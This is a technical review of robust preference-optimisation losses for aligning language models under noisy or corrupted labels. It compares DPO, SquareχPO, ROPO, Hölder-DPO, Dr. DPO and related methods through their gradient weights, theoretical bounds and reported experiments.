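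In the example with ten pairs, the flipped pair no longer limits the ordinary pairs' margin. As that margin rises, the flipped pair's margin falls five times as fast and its weight vanishes. This happens only because the nine ordinary pairs together outweigh the flipped pair at the start. If the flipped pair's feature difference were 10 instead of 5, it would outweigh the others at the first step, and gradient descent would settle at a slightly negative margin. A better solution exists, but the model would reach it only if it started with a margin above about 0.19.

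Zhou and colleagues believe they are the first to use the Brier score for alignment. They also mention an earlier family of preference losses that includes the "savage" loss, known from boosting. The savage loss is usually written as 1/(1 + e^(2v))², which is the Brier score with the margin rescaled, so the shape probably isn't new to the field.

### What SquareχPO adds

SquareχPO differs from DPO in its regularisation as well as its loss. It builds on χPO, a variant of DPO that adds a χ² divergence to the KL penalty. If u is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference, DPO's implicit reward is β log u and χPO's is β(u + log u). The added divergence penalises large departures from the reference much more heavily. At β = 0.1, putting a response 1 unit of reward above one whose probability hasn't changed requires multiplying its probability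 by about 22,000 under DPO, but only by about 9 under χPO.

This restraint matters for the theory because a fixed dataset covers some responses poorly. DPO's guarantees require data that cover the responses of every candidate model. With the χ² term, the data only have to cover the responses of the one good model used for comparison, a condition known as single-policy concentrability. For a given weight, though, the term makes each response's gradient larger, because differentiating u + log u multiplies it by 1 + u. A response that has become 9 times as probable therefore gets a gradient 10 times as large.

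Zhou and colleagues also clip the margin to the range from −2R to 2R before applying σ, where true rewards lie between 0 and R. Their proof bounds the error in predicted probabilities and then converts it into an error in rewards. The conversion divides by the slope of σ, which shrinks at large margins, and clipping keeps that slope from falling below its already tiny value at 2R. True reward gaps never exceed R in size, so they always fall within the clipping range. A pair outside the range gets no gradient, but with R = 3 its Brier weight would be below 0.005 anyway.

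If labels flip at a known rate η, SquareχPO also multiplies the recorded label, coded as +1 or −1, by 1/(1 − 2η). It then fits 2σ(z) − 1 to the result, which is right on average. Up to a constant, the weight becomes

σ(z)σ(−z) · [σ(−z) + η/(1 − 2η)].

The bracketed term is rDPO's weight, so the corrected loss has the same weight ratio as rDPO. Unlike rDPO's loss, it gives little weight to extreme pairs and has a lower bound.

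### Guarantees under random flips and Huber corruption

The theorems bound the gap in average true reward between the comparison model and the trained one. For n pairs and known random flips, the gap is at most of the order of

κ · √(log|Π|/n) / (1 − 2η),

where |Π| is the number of candidate models and κ grows with R and with how poorly the data cover the comparison model. By Zhou and colleagues' account, the earlier guarantee for rDPO shrinks only as n^(−1/4), even for linear models. Halving the error would then take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. For more general models, they say, rDPO's bound never reaches zero.

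Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, obtain the same rate with a log loss, so the squared loss doesn't seem to explain the difference. They combine the χ² term with −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)], the likelihood loss that Chowdhury and colleagues had set aside as biased.

Zhou and colleagues proved that the gap grows by at most κ√α under Huber corruption at rate α, and SquareχPO doesn't need to know α. Weng and colleagues improved this bound to κα for the same algorithm, so 1 per cent corruption adds at most 0.01κ instead of 0.1κ. They also showed that no method can do better, up to the factor κ.

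The improvement is possible because both papers assume that each label independently has a probability α of coming from the bad source. The recorded frequency for any pair is then within α of the true one, and so is the prediction of a flexible model trained on enough data. But this assumption excludes an adversary that reverses every label on one topic. If that topic made up a fraction α of the pairs, the mean squared error could be about α and its root about √α, as in the older bound.

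Correcting for random flips can also magnify other errors. If the corruption happens after the random flips, its term in the bound becomes κα/(1 − 2η), which is 5κα at η = 0.4.

These bounds describe rates and give little information about actual sizes. κ contains the factor e^(2R), which is about 400 at R = 3. Corruption of 1 per cent then contributes at least 4 to the bound, before unstated constants, even though the true reward can vary by only 3.

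Neither paper proves a Huber guarantee for the log loss. Weng and colleagues leave the question open because, they say, the log loss is unbounded and a few corrupted labels could dominate the total. But clipping in their own log-loss algorithm keeps each pair's loss below log(1 + e^(2R)), or about 6 at R = 3. With unlimited data, a short calculation gives a guarantee. Corruption moves each recorded frequency by at most α, so the KL divergence from the recorded frequencies to the true model's predictions p is at most α²/(p(1 − p)), or 22α² at R = 3. The model that minimises the log loss does at least as well on average. Pinsker's inequality bounds squared differences in probability by half the KL divergence, so this model's predictions are within about 3.3α of the recorded frequencies and 4.3α of the true ones, in root mean square, which is also linear in α. Only a proof for finite datasets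 is missing, so the present theory doesn't establish that the log loss is worse under this kind of corruption.

### Small experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions and no language model. When one of three actions won all its comparisons, DPO gave it a probability of 1 at every value of τ, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. This supports their argument about overfitting, but none of the tests involved flipped labels.

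Zhou and colleagues ran one small test with a language model. They had GPT-4o write 1,697 pairs of financial choices, in which the less risky option was the winner, and trained GPT2-large on them with corrupted labels. Llama 3 70B compared the trained model's outputs with those of the model before preference training. When the corruption came before the random flips, SquareχPO won 67.0 per cent of comparisons and χPO won 64.2 per cent. In the reverse order, they won 60.0 and 59.8 per cent.

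With about 170 test prompts, the sampling error of a single run is nearly 4 points, so averaging over five runs doesn't make a gap of 2.8 points convincing. Every pair also had the same probability of being corrupted, so the experiment tested random flips and not the uneven errors that Huber's model allows. The settings imply overall flip rates of about 40 per cent in the first condition and 44 per cent in the second. SquareχPO as defined in the paper also includes the correction for known flips, which plain χPO lacks, so even a real advantage might not be due to the squared loss.

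Weng and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the same financial data, using three losses that all correct for the flip rate: the likelihood loss, a debiased log loss like rDPO's, and the squared loss. At a flip rate of 38 per cent, average win rates were all between about 64 and 66 per cent, and they judged the three losses comparable.

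## Losses that reduce the weight of strongly contradicted pairs

The Brier score gives almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts, but a flipped pair still weighs e^m times as much as its correct copy. Several other losses lower this ratio as well as the weight. They come from different theories, including robust statistics and distributionally robust optimisation, but most are closely related to the sigmoid loss.

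### The sigmoid loss

A pair's sigmoid loss is σ(−z), the model's probability for the opposite label. If we sampled a winner for each pair from the model's probabilities, the average loss would be the expected share of samples that disagree with the labels. Minimising this loss is therefore close to minimising the number of pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and no single label can add more than 1 to the total loss.

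The weight is

w(z) = σ(z)σ(−z),

which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.105 at z = ±2 and 0.018 at z = ±4. The formula gives the same value for z and −z, so a flipped pair weighs the same as its correct copy, and random flips slow learning without reversing it.

β affects how soon the loss begins to discount a label, because z is β times the change in log-odds from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.105 once training has shifted the log-odds by 20 against the label. At β = 0.5, a shift of 4 reduces the weight to the same value. A value of β that suits DPO may therefore not suit a redescending loss.

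Nishimori and colleagues used the theory of symmetric losses to develop SymPO, which trains on a fixed dataset as DPO does but uses a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid. Their guarantee of a better policy holds for any classification-calibrated loss, including DPO's logistic loss. With unlimited data and a flexible model, minimizing a classification-calibrated loss also minimizes the classification error rate.

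### ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss

The loss that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for their method, ROPO, adds a multiple of the sigmoid loss to DPO's:

ROPO(z) = C · [ℓ(z) + ασ(−z)], where C = 4α/(1 + α)².

They began with the weight they wanted and integrated it to get the loss. The weight is

w(z) = C · σ(−z) · [1 + ασ(z)].

The parameter α is at least 1 and sets how much the sigmoid part counts, while C scales the maximum weight to 1. With s = σ(−z), the weight is C[(1 + α)s − αs²], a parabola that peaks at s = (1 + α)/(2α). At α = 1 the peak is at s = 1, so the weight keeps rising as the model contradicts the label more strongly, as in DPO. At α = 14, the value used in the main experiments, the peak is at s = 0.54, or z = −0.14.

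With α = 14, ROPO's weight falls from its peak of 1 to 0.59 at z = −2 and 0.31 at z = −4. As z decreases further, the sigmoid part vanishes and the DPO part keeps the weight above C, which is 0.25. Liang and colleagues also tried α = 6 and α = 30, which give a C of about one half and one eighth. Because the weight never reaches zero, ROPO is not redescending by the strict definition, and its loss has no upper limit.

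The weight ratio is

w(−m)/w(m) = e^m · [1 + ασ(−m)] / [1 + ασ(m)].

At α = 14, this ratio is 1.5 at m = 2 and 4.6 at m = 4, compared with 7.4 and 55 for DPO. At large margins it approaches e^m/(1 + α), so ROPO reduces DPO's ratio by a factor of at most 15, and the ratio still grows with the margin.

Theorem 3.4 in their paper covers only the sigmoid part. It shows that the all-or-nothing optimum of the sigmoid loss does not change at any flip rate below one half.

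Liang and colleagues keep some DPO loss for two reasons. It leads to softer probabilities, which they say could prevent a language model from discriminating against minorities, and its aggressive weighting may help on clean datasets, although they consider such datasets rare. A short calculation shows how much softness survives. If a share P of the recorded labels favours the better response, the pushes cancel where

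σ(−m) − (1 − P) + α(2P − 1)σ(m)σ(−m) = 0.

For P = 0.6 and α = 14, the solution is m = 2.04, which gives a predicted probability of 88 per cent. The model therefore predicts that 12 per cent of annotators prefer the less popular response, when 40 per cent do. With β = 0.1, ROPO's optimum multiplies the odds of the more popular response by about 700 million, whereas DPO's multiplies them by 58. The DPO part keeps ROPO's optimum finite, which the sigmoid loss alone can't do, but it preserves little of the disagreement between annotators.

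ROPO is also the name of a training procedure that filters the data. Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights, and minimise the weighted loss over both the model and the weights. The best weights are all either 0 or 1 (their Theorem 3.1), so the procedure alternates between training the model and dropping the pairs with the highest loss (20 per cent of all pairs by default). This filtering acts as a redescending weight that drops from 1 to 0 in a single step as a pair's loss rises.

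Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, which may be important. To recover the prompt, a repair step samples several new responses from the model and pairs each with each of the two original responses, always marking the original as the winner. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This assumes that the model's new response is worse than either original, even the one labelled the loser. As the model improves, that assumption will fail more often, and the repair step may then create wrong labels.

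### A family between DPO and the sigmoid loss

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy in 2018 for classifiers trained on noisy labels. Applied to the probability of a preference label, it is

(1 − σ(z)^γ)/γ.

As γ shrinks to zero this becomes −log σ(z), the DPO loss, and at γ = 1 it is σ(−z), the sigmoid loss. For any positive γ the loss stays below 1/γ. The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)σ(−z), so the weight is

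w(z) = σ(z)^γ · σ(−z).

The second factor is DPO's weight, and the first discounts labels that the model finds improbable. The weight peaks at z = log γ, which is −0.69 at γ = 0.5 and 0 at γ = 1. Because σ(−m)/σ(m) = e^(−m), the weight ratio is

w(−m)/w(m) = e^m · (e^(−m))^γ = e^((1−γ)m).

Raising γ from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the exponent steadily from DPO's value to zero. At γ = 0.5 and m = 4, a flipped pair weighs 7.4 times as much as its correct copy, compared with 55 times under DPO.

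The optimum follows from the ratio. Correct and flipped pairs balance where w(−m)/w(m) = P/(1 − P), which gives

m = log(P/(1 − P))/(1 − γ).

This margin is DPO's best margin divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, it doubles from 1.39 to 2.77 on a unanimous pair with 20 per cent of labels flipped. That is an improvement, because the best margin would be infinite without the flips. The margin also doubles on an accurately labelled pair where annotators split 80 to 20, but there the increase is an error because 1.39 was already correct. The table gives the probability that a flexible model would assign to the better response after training with each loss on unlimited data.

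| Share of labels for the better response | DPO | Generalised cross-entropy, γ = 0.5 | ROPO, α = 14 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

If γ is greater than 1, the ratio falls below one and a pair gets more weight when its label agrees with the model. The balance point then moves to a negative margin and becomes unstable. At γ = 2, with 80 per cent of labels favouring the better response, it lies at m = −1.39. A group of pairs with a margin above that point moves towards the correct ranking, while a group below it moves further away, even though 80 per cent of its labels disagree with the model. Every margin starts at zero, so every group begins above the balance point, but training on other pairs can push a group below it.

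### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues came to the same weight through robust statistics. They note that DPO minimises the KL divergence from the recorded labels to the model's predictions, and that this divergence is very sensitive to contaminated data. They replace it with the Hölder divergence, a broader family, and settle on one member, the density power divergence. Apart from a constant, their objective is

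−(1 + γ) · E[σ(z)^γ] + γ · ∫σ^(1+γ).

Only the first term involves the recorded labels, and its slope contains the factor σ(z)^γ · σ(−z). A flipped pair enters the influence function through this factor, which is the same as the weight in generalised cross-entropy. For any γ above zero, the factor goes to zero as z goes to minus infinity, so the loss is redescending, provided that ∇log π stays bounded.

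The loss in their code has a different weight. They regard the integral as intractable and replace it with the average of σ(z)^(1+γ) over the training pairs, so the second term now depends on the recorded labels too. Differentiating both terms gives

w(z) = γ(1 + γ)[σ(z)^γ σ(−z) − σ(z)^(1+γ) σ(−z)] = γ(1 + γ) · σ(z)^γ · σ(−z)².

Because of the extra factor σ(−z), this loss's weight ratio is e^((2−γ)m), so the weight is symmetric at γ = 2 instead of γ = 1.

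The approximation matters more than it may seem to. A given pair has only two possible labels, so the integral over labels is just σ(z)^(1+γ) + σ(−z)^(1+γ), which anyone can compute exactly. With this sum in place of the approximation, the weight becomes

γ(1 + γ) · σ(z)σ(−z)² · [σ(z)^(γ−1) + σ(−z)^(γ−1)].

The bracket has the same value at z and −z, so the ratio is again e^m for every γ, as it must be for a proper loss. The exact version would limit the influence of extreme pairs as the Brier score does, but under random flips it would settle at the same margin as DPO. The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues train resists flips more strongly than the exact version would because it uses an approximation, which they call coarse and list as a limitation.

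Their experiments include values of γ up to 8, well beyond the symmetric point. For the loss in the code, the unstable balance point is at −log(P/(1 − P))/(γ − 2). At γ = 6 and a flip rate of 40 per cent, a group of pairs that would be unanimous without the flips would drift towards the wrong ranking if its margin fell below −0.10.

### How Hölder-DPO estimates the flip rate

If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the model in effect fits only the clean part of the data, which makes up a share 1 − η of the whole. The model's probabilities add up to 1 and those of the clean part to 1 − η, so Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model by a free factor ξ and look for the value that fits best. That value has a closed form,

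ξ = E[σ(z)^γ] / ∫σ^(1+γ),

and 1 − ξ is the estimated flip rate. The need for this factor explains their choice of divergence. With the γ-divergence, another robust member of the Hölder family, ξ cancels out of the objective and the data cannot determine it.

The estimate relies on the tail assumption that, for a model fitted to clean data, σ(z)^γ averages close to zero over flipped pairs, so these pairs add almost nothing to the numerator. This is easier to satisfy with a larger γ. If the model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.2, σ(z)^γ is 0.45 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.04 at γ = 2. However, on a pair where annotators split 60 to 40, a label for the less popular response still contributes 0.16 at γ = 2, nearly half of the 0.36 that the majority label contributes.

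The integral is again a problem. If the average over the training data replaces it, ξ can never fall below 1, because a probability raised to the power γ is never smaller than the same probability raised to the power 1 + γ. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply by the mean probability. With p for the probability σ(z) that the trained model gives to a recorded label, the estimator is

ξ̂ = mean(p) · mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)).

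The estimated flip rate is the larger of zero and 1 − ξ̂. (The paper's main formula takes the smaller, which is presumably a misprint because it would never give a positive rate.) As the paper points out, the estimator is exact if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0.

Short of that ideal, it mostly measures how unequal the model's probabilities are. Rearranging the formula gives

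1 − ξ̂ = Cov(p, p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is zero when all labels have the same probability. At γ = 2, consider a dataset in which 20 per cent of labels are flipped and every true margin is m. The estimate is 11 per cent at m = 1, 17 per cent at m = 2 and almost 20 per cent at m = 4, so a hesitant model underestimates the rate. Now consider a dataset with no flips, in which the model gives half of the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other half, on ambiguous pairs, 0.5. The estimate is 13 per cent. And if the model has memorised every wrong label, all the probabilities approach 1 and the estimate approaches zero.

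The last step ranks the pairs by p and marks the lowest as mislabelled, up to the estimated number. Errors in the estimate therefore directly change how many pairs the method removes.

### Dr. DPO and the dispute over its weight

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derived Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimisation. This technique usually trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a fixed distance of the original, so examples with a high loss count for more. That would increase the influence of flipped labels. Wu and colleagues also refer to the worst case, but their objective picks the most favourable reweighting, the one that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels. This shifts weight towards pairs that the model already agrees with.

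With distance measured by KL divergence, this leads to the loss −β′ log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)], where β′ is unrelated to DPO's β. The full weight of a pair, including the average that scales it, is

w(z) = σ(z)^(1/β′) · σ(−z) / E[σ(z)^(1/β′)].

Wu and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with two pairs whose log-likelihoods are −0.1 and −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the first pair gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. At their default of β′ = 1, the same calculation gives milder weights of 1.42 and 0.58.

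The denominator is the same for every pair, so the relative weights are those of generalised cross-entropy with γ = 1/β′. The two losses also have the same minimum on a full dataset, because minimising either −β′ log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)] or generalised cross-entropy maximises E[σ(z)^(1/β′)]. At the default setting, Dr. DPO is therefore the sigmoid loss with a logarithm around its average. The value β′ = 2, which Wu and colleagues describe as risk-tolerant, corresponds to γ = 0.5. Their conservative example, β′ = 0.5, corresponds to γ = 2 and so has the unstable balance point.

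Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that Dr. DPO is not redescending. Their proof starts from the correct gradient, whose denominator is an average over the whole dataset, but their stated influence function averages the denominator over the flipped pairs alone. This makes the flipped pairs' average reweighting factor 1, however improbable their labels are. The discount σ(z)^(1/β′) therefore cancels, leaving DPO's σ(−z), which tends to 1.

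The denominator should instead drop out, because the average gradient over the whole dataset is zero at the optimum, and dividing every pair's gradient by the same number does not change that. A flipped pair's influence therefore keeps the factor σ(z)^(1/β′) · σ(−z), which vanishes as z → −∞. Wu and colleagues' gradient is right, and under the assumptions Fujisawa and colleagues make for their own loss, Dr. DPO is redescending for any finite β′.

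In practice the denominator comes from a small batch, which weakens the property. In a batch of four at β′ = 1, with three pairs at z = 2 and one flipped pair at z = −4, the flipped pair gets a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.98 under DPO. But if every pair in the batch is strongly contradicted, the denominator shrinks along with the numerators, which offsets the reduction in their weights. A fixed loss such as the sigmoid weights each pair independently of the rest of the batch.

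### Capping within a batch

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep the logistic loss but deliberately make the adjustment to each pair depend on its batch. They use only the model's own margins to adjust the pairs that stand out in each batch. They aim to address "gradient dominance", in which a few pairs supply most of the gradient. When they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia with DPO, the top 30 per cent of pairs in a batch supplied a growing share of the gradient energy.

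DPO would also show some of this pattern on clean data, because its weight decreases for pairs the model has learned and stays high for hard ones. The comparison also favours CompassDPO. DPO ran for three epochs and CompassDPO for one, so some of the difference may come from DPO's longer training.

The first adjustment mixes the loss with that of the opposite label,

(1 − u)ℓ(z) + uℓ(−z),

where u is between 0 and 1 and is zero for most pairs. Liu and colleagues choose u according to how much a pair's loss would fall if its label were reversed. For the logistic loss that gain is exactly −z, so the method selects the pairs with the most negative labelled margins. A function called sparsemax, which resembles softmax but can return exact zeros, divides a fixed budget among them. Because early margins are unreliable, the adjustment begins only after 30 per cent of training.

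The weight of a selected pair is σ(−z) − u. This is cDPO's weight with a separate noise parameter u for each pair, so it avoids cDPO's main drawback of reducing every pair's weight equally. Setting u = 1 reverses the label completely, but on a strongly contradicted pair this mostly removes the pair's influence on the gradient. At z = −4, the weight changes from 0.98 to −0.02, because the model's ranking already matches the reversed label. A correctly labelled hard pair with an equally negative margin loses its influence in the same way.

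The second adjustment caps large losses. The method sets a threshold τ at a chosen quantile of the batch's losses and pulls every loss above it part of the way down:

(1 − λ) · loss + λτ.

If τ is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, this multiplies the pair's weight by 1 − λ. A hard cap would replace the loss with τ, so the pair would contribute no gradient. Liu and colleagues choose the softer form because many high-loss pairs are hard examples that carry useful information. The value of λ rises as the loss goes further above τ, and the capping gets stronger when a batch contains many negative or small margins.

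Under DPO, a pair's effect on the model depends on its gradient weight. A flipped pair at z = −8 has twice the loss of one at z = −4, but their weights are nearly equal, at 0.9997 and 0.98. Capping losses at a batch quantile helps because it scales down the weights of pairs above that threshold. The threshold is relative, so every batch has pairs above it, even if all of its labels are right. A fixed redescending loss makes no such reduction when the model agrees with every label in the batch.

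### The weights side by side

The table compares the losses for one pair with a true margin of 2, first correctly labelled and then flipped. The raw weights are on different scales because some losses are larger than others. The last column therefore scales each loss to match DPO's weight of 0.5 at the start of training, then gives w(m) + w(−m), the amount by which one flip shifts the gradient.

| Loss | Correct label | Flipped label | Weight ratio | Shift per flip, rescaled |
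|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.781 | 41 | 1.00 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.244 | 1.006 | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Brier | 0.025 | 0.185 | 7.4 | 0.42 |
| Sigmoid | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.396 | 0.585 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Hölder factor, γ = 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.304 | 2.7 | 0.59 |
| Hölder-DPO as coded, γ = 2 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 1.0 | 0.18 |

Before division by the batch average, Dr. DPO's weights equal those in the sigmoid row when β′ = 1 and those of the Hölder factor when β′ = 2.

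cDPO and rDPO change the ratio in opposite directions, but neither changes the rescaled shift, because each only adds a constant to DPO's weight. The Brier and sigmoid losses have the same shift at every margin and differ only in how they divide it. The Brier score puts most of it on the flipped label, while the sigmoid loss splits it evenly by giving the correct label more weight.

ROPO's weight is close to the sigmoid loss's at this margin, but it has a floor, so the two diverge as the margin grows. At m = 4, the rescaled weight for a flipped pair is 0.15 under ROPO and 0.04 under the sigmoid loss.

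The flipped column also gives the weight of a hard pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 2. On the rescaled measure, its weight is 0.88 under DPO, 0.29 under ROPO, 0.21 under the sigmoid loss and 0.09 under Hölder-DPO as coded.

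## What the lower weight costs in learning speed

A hard pair and a mislabelled pair can have the same labelled margin, and a loss that depends only on that margin then gives them the same weight. If the loss slows the memorising of wrong labels, it slows the learning of hard pairs at the same margin equally. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the labels the model contradicts are wrong, and on how much the model can learn from the correct ones.

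### How many contradicted labels are wrong

Suppose that every pair has a clear answer, that labels flip at random at rate η, and that the model ranks a share A of pairs correctly. The model contradicts a wrong label when it ranks the pair correctly, which happens for a share ηA of all pairs. It contradicts a right label when it ranks the pair wrongly, which happens for a share (1 − η)(1 − A). Wrong labels outnumber hard pairs only if

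A > 1 − η.

At a flip rate of 20 per cent, wrong labels make up 27 per cent of the labels the model contradicts if it ranks 60 per cent of pairs correctly, and 69 per cent if it ranks 90 per cent correctly. At a flip rate of 5 per cent, most contradicted labels are correct until the model reaches 95 per cent accuracy. Lowering the weight of contradicted labels therefore slows learning most early in training and on fairly clean data.

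We can't measure A directly from noisy data, but it determines the model's average agreement with held-out labels, which is η + (1 − 2η)A. At the break-even point, agreement is 1 − 2η(1 − η), or 68 per cent at η = 0.2 and about 90 per cent at η = 0.05. This calculation averages over all margins. If the model is right more often when it is confident, the share of wrong labels grows as z becomes more negative, which is the main argument for a redescending weight.

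### Why DPO gives misranked pairs more weight

Rafailov and colleagues warn that a model can degenerate without DPO's weighting. They base this warning on an ablation, which they illustrate with two summaries of Reddit posts. Both summaries consist almost entirely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

These samples come from a baseline called Unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the labelled loser. Rafailov and colleagues left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were generally meaningless. They believe this happened because the method minimises the loser's likelihood without constraint.

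If both terms count equally, this baseline is the unhinged loss, since the reference model's probabilities are constants and drop out of the gradient. Its weight is the same at every margin, so it keeps increasing a pair's margin long after the model has learned the pair. The model can always increase the margin by making the loser less probable, and nothing stops this from ruining its general ability to write. DPO avoids this because its weight falls to 0.02 by z = 4, where the sigmoid loss has almost the same weight.

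The ablation is therefore good evidence that the weight should fall as positive margins grow, but DPO and the redescending losses both have that property. The ablation doesn't show whether the weight should keep rising as margins become more negative. A better test would be to hold the weight at 0.5 for every negative margin and otherwise leave DPO unchanged.

### Evidence that misranked pairs teach little

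*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO's emphasis on misranked pairs is wasted. It builds on the finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the model misranked before training. But every implicit reward is zero before training, so these pairs can only be misranked by the reference model's own probabilities, and DPO gives them the same starting weight as any other pair, 0.5. The finding shows that DPO often moves a pair too little to reverse the reference model's preference, but not that a high weight achieves nothing.

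Their loss multiplies DPO's by σ(z)^γ, a factor that shrinks for pairs ranked against their labels. It reverses the focal loss used in computer vision, which emphasises examples that the model gets wrong. Differentiating gives the weight

w(z) = σ(z)^γ · σ(−z) · [1 + γ log σ(z)].

At γ = 0.05, the setting Liu and colleagues use, this weight peaks at about z = −2.2, where the model gives the label a probability of 10 per cent. Their paper describes the weight as bell-shaped, but places the peak at margins close to zero. With the peak at −2.2, FocalPO still gives moderately misranked pairs more weight than correctly ranked ones, though it gives them less weight than DPO does.

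The FocalPO paper also tests a loss that emphasises misranked pairs more than DPO does, using the original focal factor, σ(−z)^γ, with γ = 1. That loss did worse than DPO, while FocalPO did better than DPO by 0.7 to 6.5 points, depending on the model and benchmark. However, FocalPO changes DPO's weighting much less than the other loss does. At z = −0.5, a pair's weight relative to an undecided pair (z = 0) is 1.24 under DPO, 1.21 under FocalPO (3 per cent lower) and 1.46 under the other loss (17 per cent higher). The two modified losses also shared a learning rate, while DPO ran with its official settings. It seems plausible from this result that strong extra emphasis on misranked pairs hurts, but the evidence for reducing DPO's own emphasis is weaker.

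Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed hard pairs altogether. They split the data at random into halves, trained a DPO model on each half, and used it to compute the loss of every pair in the other half. They did this three times, training six models in all, and ranked pairs by average held-out loss. The ranking correlated strongly (about 0.93) with a measure that takes more compute, the training step after which a model keeps a pair's margin above 0.4. Models from different runs learned pairs in much the same order, which suggests that difficulty is partly a property of the pair.

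Training on only the easiest 50 or 60 per cent of pairs beat training on all of them, across four models and two datasets. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, dropping the hardest half raised win rates by about 10 points for one model and 16 for another, although the method also favours longer responses. It made little difference whether the easy pairs were sorted by difficulty or shuffled, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

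Gao and colleagues conclude that the discarded pairs were mostly too difficult for the model, not mislabelled. In one test, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40 per cent of pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. This is weak evidence against label errors, because it rules out only that clearly more than half of the group was mislabelled. If exactly half of the group had wrong labels, or 20 per cent of all pairs, flipping would correct those labels and make the other half wrong. They also ran the test on a small dataset that they describe as high-quality, and hard pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which they say contains mislabelled examples.

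Two other results support them better. Correcting the labels that a strong reward model judged wrong in UltraFeedback raised win rates by less than 1 point. And when they trained models of different sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, performance peaked after 64 per cent of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters and after 81 per cent for one with 14 billion. Model size doesn't change whether a label is correct, so at least some of the pairs after the smaller model's peak were correctly labelled but too hard for it. However, a later peak in sorted training also means more training steps, which a larger model may tolerate better for other reasons.

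If these findings hold generally, ignoring the hardest pairs may do no harm, or may even help. But the findings are based on average win rates over general prompts, which a failure on a rare topic would barely change. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which a filter might discard because of one wrong label. A loss that ignores contradicted labels could similarly keep the model from learning from a correctly labelled pair on such a prompt.

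### How long a hard pair takes to recover

A lower weight slows learning on a single hard pair, and the pair's escape time measures how long that learning takes. Escape time is the time the margin takes to climb from z = −a to 0. If the margin rises at a rate equal to the pair's own weight, with no help from other pairs, the escape time is the integral of 1/w(z) between those margins. Scaling each weight so that its highest value is 1 makes the escape times of different losses comparable.

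For DPO, 1/w(z) = 1 + e^z, and the escape time is

a + 1 − e^(−a).

For the sigmoid loss, the scaled weight is 4σ(z)σ(−z), and the escape time is

a/2 + (e^a − e^(−a))/4.

The first grows in proportion to the distance, and the second grows exponentially. The table gives the results for these and four other losses, calculated in the same way.

| Loss | From z = −2 | From z = −4 | From z = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
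| DPO | 2.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 23 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, γ = 0.5 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 42 |
| Brier | 2.3 | 10 | 450 |
| Sigmoid | 2.8 | 16 | 750 |
| Hölder-DPO as coded, γ = 2 | 4.3 | 110 | 280,000 |

Starting from a margin of −2, most of the losses are about equally fast. This is partly due to the scaling, because DPO comes close to its highest weight only at very negative margins, while the sigmoid loss has its highest weight at zero. From −4, the sigmoid loss takes three times as long as DPO, and from −8, over 80 times as long. Under the last three losses, a pair at −8 would stay there for an entire ordinary training run unless other pairs moved it.

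ROPO is a compromise between learning speed and protection against mislabelled pairs. Its weight never falls below a quarter of its peak, so each further unit of negative margin adds only about 4 units of time. But the times in the table also apply to a mislabelled pair that the model is about to memorise, so the protection is correspondingly weak.

Related pairs can shorten these times considerably. Suppose a group of hard pairs shares a feature, the model ranks all of them wrongly with m = −4, and 20 per cent of their labels are flipped. The correct labels outnumber the flipped ones, so the group's common margin rises, reaching zero after 6.8 units of time under DPO and 26 under the sigmoid loss.

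### How often margins become so negative

Every pair starts at z = 0 and reaches −4 only if training on other pairs pushes it there. The log-odds of its two responses must shift against the label by 4/β, which is 8 at β = 0.5, 40 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.01. If each response has 200 tokens and the two move equally in opposite directions, the log-probability per token changes by an average of 0.02, 0.1 and 1 respectively. Ordinary fine-tuning seems able to produce the first two changes. The third should be rare, because it would multiply or divide the probability of a typical token by 2.7.

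The choice of β may therefore matter more than the choice of loss. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.01, as did Liu and colleagues for one of their two models. At that value, few pairs should reach the margins at which the losses in the table diverge, so these experiments provide little evidence about the weights at those margins.

Label noise also limits the margins. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the common margin of a group settles at 1.39 under DPO, so a typical flipped pair has a margin of −1.39. The escape time from that margin is 2.1 under DPO and 1.6 under the sigmoid loss, so the sigmoid loss gives little protection there and loses little learning speed. Labels contradict the model more strongly than this mainly on topics where the other labels are reliable.

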